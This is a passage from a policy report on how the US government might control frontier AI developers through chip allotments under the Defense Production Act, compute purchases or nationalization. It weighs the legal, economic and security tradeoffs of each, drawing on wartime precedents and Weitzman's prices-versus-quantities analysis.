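American officials could tell Nvidia whom to supply, but they could not direct TSMC or SK Hynix as the WPB directed American steel mills. They could not, for example, order TSMC to make more chips or SK Hynix to move memory from Nvidia's products to Google's. The plan could divide finished chips among users but would have much less influence over how many chips were made and of which types.

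The plan would also have to cover the computing that American companies use overseas. If it counted only chips in the United States, a developer could rent a cluster in another country and still claim its full share at home. Counting all the computing a company uses, wherever it is, would close this gap but would depend on reports from foreign data centers. The withdrawn export rule of January 2025 is a partial precedent. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how the rule governed where buyers could install chips and how they had to protect them.

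Cooperation from allies would make both problems easier to solve. CNAS sees a role for Pax Silica, an initiative through which the United States and its partners coordinate on chip supply chains. Taiwan and South Korea would have little reason to help with a plan that sent nearly all the chips to American companies. The 110,000 H100-equivalents for allied countries in the example are therefore partly a way to secure their help in obtaining the other 890,000.

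## Allocation and nationalization compared

A chip plan would give the government great influence over AI developers without ownership of them. Some people think the government should own them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it when people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake.

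Others reject state control as well as state ownership. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management, usually in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. People who hold this view would not accept an allotment plan as a compromise, because officials would still decide who could develop AI.

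Many proposals and forecasts fall between these positions. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the US government will tighten its control step by step as security concerns grow. It calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favors a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs at one cluster. Several parties would share decisions, partly because other countries might see a purely national project as a threat.

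The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. In this report, the word means a transfer of ownership, so that ownership can be considered separately from control.

### The argument for allocation

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes close to proposing allocation as a substitute for nationalization. A footnote suggests that the president could use the DPA to reserve so much computing for a government project that nobody else could train a leading model. The companies would stay private, although the result might resemble nationalization. The footnote adds that experts disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (TBPN Digest, 2026) describes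 the DPA's priority power as "control without equity."

The argument for allocation can be put in four steps:

1. What the government wants from AI developers depends on who gets computing power.
2. Officials can measure computing power and withhold it.
3. Companies will obey the allotments and keep investing.
4. The government can therefore get what it wants without owning the companies.

Officials could measure and withhold new chips fairly well, because few companies make them. AI developers also have more equipment that officials could control than most software companies do. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard compares them to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, gas turbines and connections to the electricity grid. Presidents have mostly used the DPA to redirect such physical goods. But officials would have much less control over installed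 or smuggled chips, and would find it hard to tell what any chips were being used for.

Companies would probably obey a clear legal order, but they are less likely to keep investing. Manufacturers held back on investment in 1940 and 1941 because they feared a postwar glut. AI companies now pay for their own data centers because they expect to decide what runs in them. They would be less willing to pay if officials could leave a finished data center without chips or give more chips to a competitor.

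The government could reassure investors by guaranteeing chip allotments for years ahead, but each guarantee would leave it fewer chips to redirect. It could also pay for the data centers itself, which would bring back public ownership in another form. The wartime plan avoided much of this problem because everyone expected the war to end, whereas competition in AI has no comparable end date.

### What allocation could achieve

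The remaining question is how far the government's aims depend on who gets computing power. The answer differs from one aim to another.

#### Computing power for defense

This is the easiest aim to reach without nationalization, through priority orders for chips or a monthly reserve of cluster time.

However, computing power alone would not give the armed forces a good model. They would also need the developer's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it can do) and engineers who knew how to adapt the model. A government that owned the developer could order it to supply both. The government can also get both through an ordinary contract if the two sides agree on terms, so ownership would matter most in a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

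#### Limits on the largest training runs

Chip allotments could slow a developer's training run without limiting its size. Suppose a run needs 144 million chip-hours. A developer with 100,000 chips can finish it in 60 days. If officials allow it only 50,000, it can train the same model in 120 days. If it then finds a method that needs half as much computing, the run would again take 60 days. To cap the size of a run, officials would have to count the chip-hours spent on each model and lower the limit as methods improved.

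The DPA might not support such a cap. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Congress wrote the act to secure goods for defense, mainly by increasing production, building stockpiles and prioritizing some orders. Mehra also objects to using it against dangers that have not yet appeared. A cap on training would withhold goods to prevent a future danger, so it would face both objections. The act's text is broader than Mehra's reading, but a law written specifically to authorize a cap would be much safer in court.

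Ownership would let the government immediately stop a training run of any size, but only at the developers it owned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a successful national project would have to absorb friendly AI projects and block hostile ones. The government would therefore probably still need control over computing after nationalization.

#### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without repeating the training. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect weights from determined foreign governments without their own government's help.

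Title I of the DPA lets the president attach conditions to an allocation, so officials could give chips only to companies that met security standards. Developers would have a strong incentive to meet them, since any that missed a year of new chips would fall behind. The conditions would do little about a dishonest employee or weights that thieves had already copied.

As owner, the government could put the weights on classified networks and require security clearances for the staff. It could also provide much of this security to private companies, as it does for weapons makers. The weights could still be stolen under government ownership, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants even a government-run project to have a plan for that.

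The government did choose ownership for fissile material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all of it in the country the property of a new federal commission, and private companies could not own any until Congress changed the law in 1964. That monopoly did much to control nuclear weapons, because every bomb needs its own supply of uranium or plutonium, and almost nobody outside the government had a use for either in 1946. AI differs on both points, because a model can be copied at almost no cost and AI chips have millions of civilian users.

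#### Controlling how people use finished models

Allotments are weakest at controlling the use of finished models, which need far fewer chips to run than to train and can run on chips that officials allotted for something else. Suppose a drug company receives 10,000 chips for research, and each copy of a model needs eight. The company could run 50 copies by diverting 4 percent of its chips. An inspector who checked only whether the drug research was going ahead would probably not notice.

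The government showed in June 2026 that it could control a finished model without controlling the chips or owning the company. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night, presumably because it could not quickly separate Americans from everyone else.

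Officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that kept users from Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

Anthropic kept its weights, chips and older models throughout. Cutting its chip allotment would have been a much worse tool for this purpose, because it would have slowed all of the company's work and the company could still have run Fable 5 on its remaining chips.

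The order was quick and effective but crude. It was meant to keep foreigners from using two models, but it cut off American customers too. A permanent licensing system could be more precise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release.

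State ownership would add the most control over what happens inside the company. A rule about releases does not govern what a developer does with a model before release, such as using it to speed up its own AI research. An owner could also deal with problems that the rules didn't cover. But the people running a state-owned developer would still have to notice those problems and give the right orders. The government owned the Hawley blower plant in 1944, but it still fell far behind schedule.

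#### Sharing the gains

An allotment plan could give computing power to universities and hospitals, but the profits from AI would stay with the companies' shareholders. A government stake in the companies would give the public a share of those profits. President Trump said on June 5, 2026, that the government might take stakes in leading AI developers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes him calling this "a partnership in this revolution." Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part.

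Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its last funding round before the June order, so a 10 percent stake would have been worth $96.5 billion on paper. A minority stake would not by itself let officials stop a training run or secure the weights. It might make them more reluctant to regulate, since strict rules could reduce the value of the government's shares. Congress could instead tax the profits, as it did during the war, without changing who owns the company.

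### Buying computing power

The government could also buy chips or rent cluster time, and either use them or pass them on. Dodge points out that Title III of the DPA allows purchases for resale as well as for the government's own use. Purchases above $50 million normally need approval from Congress, though presidents often waive the restrictions. The larger limit is money, since Congress gave the fund for such purchases only $588 million in fiscal year 2024.

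Whether a government should offer a price or order a quantity is an old question in economics. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, published in 1974, considered an official who wants a good but does not know exactly what it costs to make. If the official names a price, producers decide how much to supply, and the amount may turn out wrong. If the official orders a quantity, the amount is certain but may cost more than it is worth. Weitzman derived a formula for the advantage of naming a price:

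Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the official is about the cost of an additional unit. C″ is how fast that cost rises as output grows. B″ is how fast the benefit of an additional unit changes, and it is negative because each unit is usually worth less than the one before. A price works better than an order when Δ is positive and worse when Δ is negative. The table shows three cases with σ² set to 1.

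| Case | C″ | B″ | Δ | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit of more units falls slowly | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Price |
| The benefit of more units falls sharply | 1 | −3 | −1 | Quantity |
| Producers are near full capacity | 20 | −3 | 0.02 | Almost no difference |

Weitzman illustrates the case for setting quantities rather than prices with a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price would be worse because too few planes might come. He expected similar situations in defense, where a country may need just enough to match an opponent.

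Chip factories are close to full capacity, so neither a higher price nor a government order would produce many more chips this year. A higher price would have more effect over several years, as new factories open. A limit on training runs is closer to the rescue example if the danger rises sharply above a certain size, since a fixed limit would stop a rich developer and a tax on large runs might not. The case for a fixed limit is weaker if nobody knows what that size is.

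The formula concerns how much producers should make. In *Is the price system or rationing more effective* (1977), Weitzman asked who should get a fixed supply. He compared selling it at the market price with giving everyone an equal share, assuming that society wants the good to go to those who need it most. The market does better when people's needs differ widely, and rationing does better when their incomes differ widely.

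Suppose there are enough chips for an average of 100 per user, but because needs differ, each user should get either 90 or 110. Equal rationing would give each user 10 chips too many or too few. In a market, purchases would reflect need, but differences in wealth would move them 30 chips above or below the right amount. Rationing is better in this case, but the market would be better if needs varied by 30 chips and wealth moved purchases by only 10.

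AI users differ widely in need and wealth, so under the model, neither prices nor rationing is best for all of them. Prices probably work well among the leading developers, since all of them can raise large sums and officials would struggle to judge their needs. Wealth matters much more when a university competes with those developers for chips. Chip rents have also been rising, and Weitzman showed that a higher market price strengthens the case for rationing because differences in wealth then have more effect.

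Two features of the model limit the comparison. The model treats need and wealth as unrelated, although a developer with a useful product can usually raise more money. It also tests equal shares, while a chip plan would give different users different amounts. Officials could do better than equal shares if they judged claims well, but worse if applicants misled them.

The case for rationing in this model depends on some users having less money than others. The government can reduce that inequality by giving poorer users money or computing power, without controlling everyone else's purchases. For research computing, government buying is therefore probably better than a national allotment plan. Buying would not solve the other problems, since the government could not keep chips from a rich developer unless it bought most of the supply.

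Officials could combine the methods by letting people sell their rations. *Queues, Rations and Market* finds that the poor do best with rations they can sell and worst with no intervention. But trading can be harmful when the public values two uses differently. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the goods are not perfect substitutes.

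### The costs of each method

| | Allotment | Purchase | Nationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Usually none to firms that lose supply | Market price of the computing | Fair value of the company |
| Incentives | Owners keep profits but cannot count on chips | Little change | Private owners no longer gain from success |
| Favoritism | Officials may favor large applicants | Officials choose who receives what they buy | Officials choose which projects continue |
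| Executive power | Repeated decisions about every large user | Limited by the budget | Direct command of the models |
| Reversal | Stop issuing allotments | Stop buying and resell the chips | Sell the company |

**Compensation.** Buying Anthropic at its $965 billion valuation would cost almost 1,300 times the $750 million limit on the DPA fund. A court might value the company differently, but no president could pay for it without Congress. Allotments cost the Treasury much less but still carry legal risk. Baker expects companies to challenge new uses of the DPA under the Fifth Amendment, among other grounds. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* suggests that a limit on computing could count as a taking if it made a developer's business unviable.

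**Staff.** A nationalized developer could lose many of its researchers. Baker reported in 2021 that a new PhD in computer science could earn as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company, while a special hiring power in the DPA capped pay at about $207,000. The government could avoid its own pay scale by hiring a private contractor to run the developer, as it did with wartime factories. Control without ownership can also drive researchers away. Gary Marcus, an AI critic quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home.

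An allotment plan would favor large developers, since they could afford specialists to prepare their claims and could show that their data centers were ready. Officials would also find it easier to deal with a few big companies than with thousands of small ones. Nationalization could be worse for competition if the government merged the leading developers into a single project. Purchases would harm competition least, provided the government opened its computing to small users.

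**Executive power.** A president who disliked a company could reduce its allotment every quarter and give a plausible reason each time. The June order raised this suspicion because it followed Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. Kahn also quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether officials were attacking the company or were just extreme about security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own model as dangerous. Officials might not need a formal order, since Baker notes that the possibility of using the DPA can be enough to get companies to agree. A court would then have little to review.

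State ownership would concentrate power more than allotment would, because the same officials would also control the models. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal power grab among the crises that a government project should prepare for, and wants Congress to give an expert board authority over the project's main decisions. The greatest advantage of an allotment plan over nationalization is probably that competing companies would still hold their own models.

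The June export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them after officials had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on June 30 that it would begin restoring access the next day.

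An allotment plan could end as soon as officials stopped issuing allotments, though a developer that had gone a year without new chips would still be far behind its competitors. Selling a nationalized developer would take much longer, and the government might get back only part of what it had paid, as happened with the war plants.
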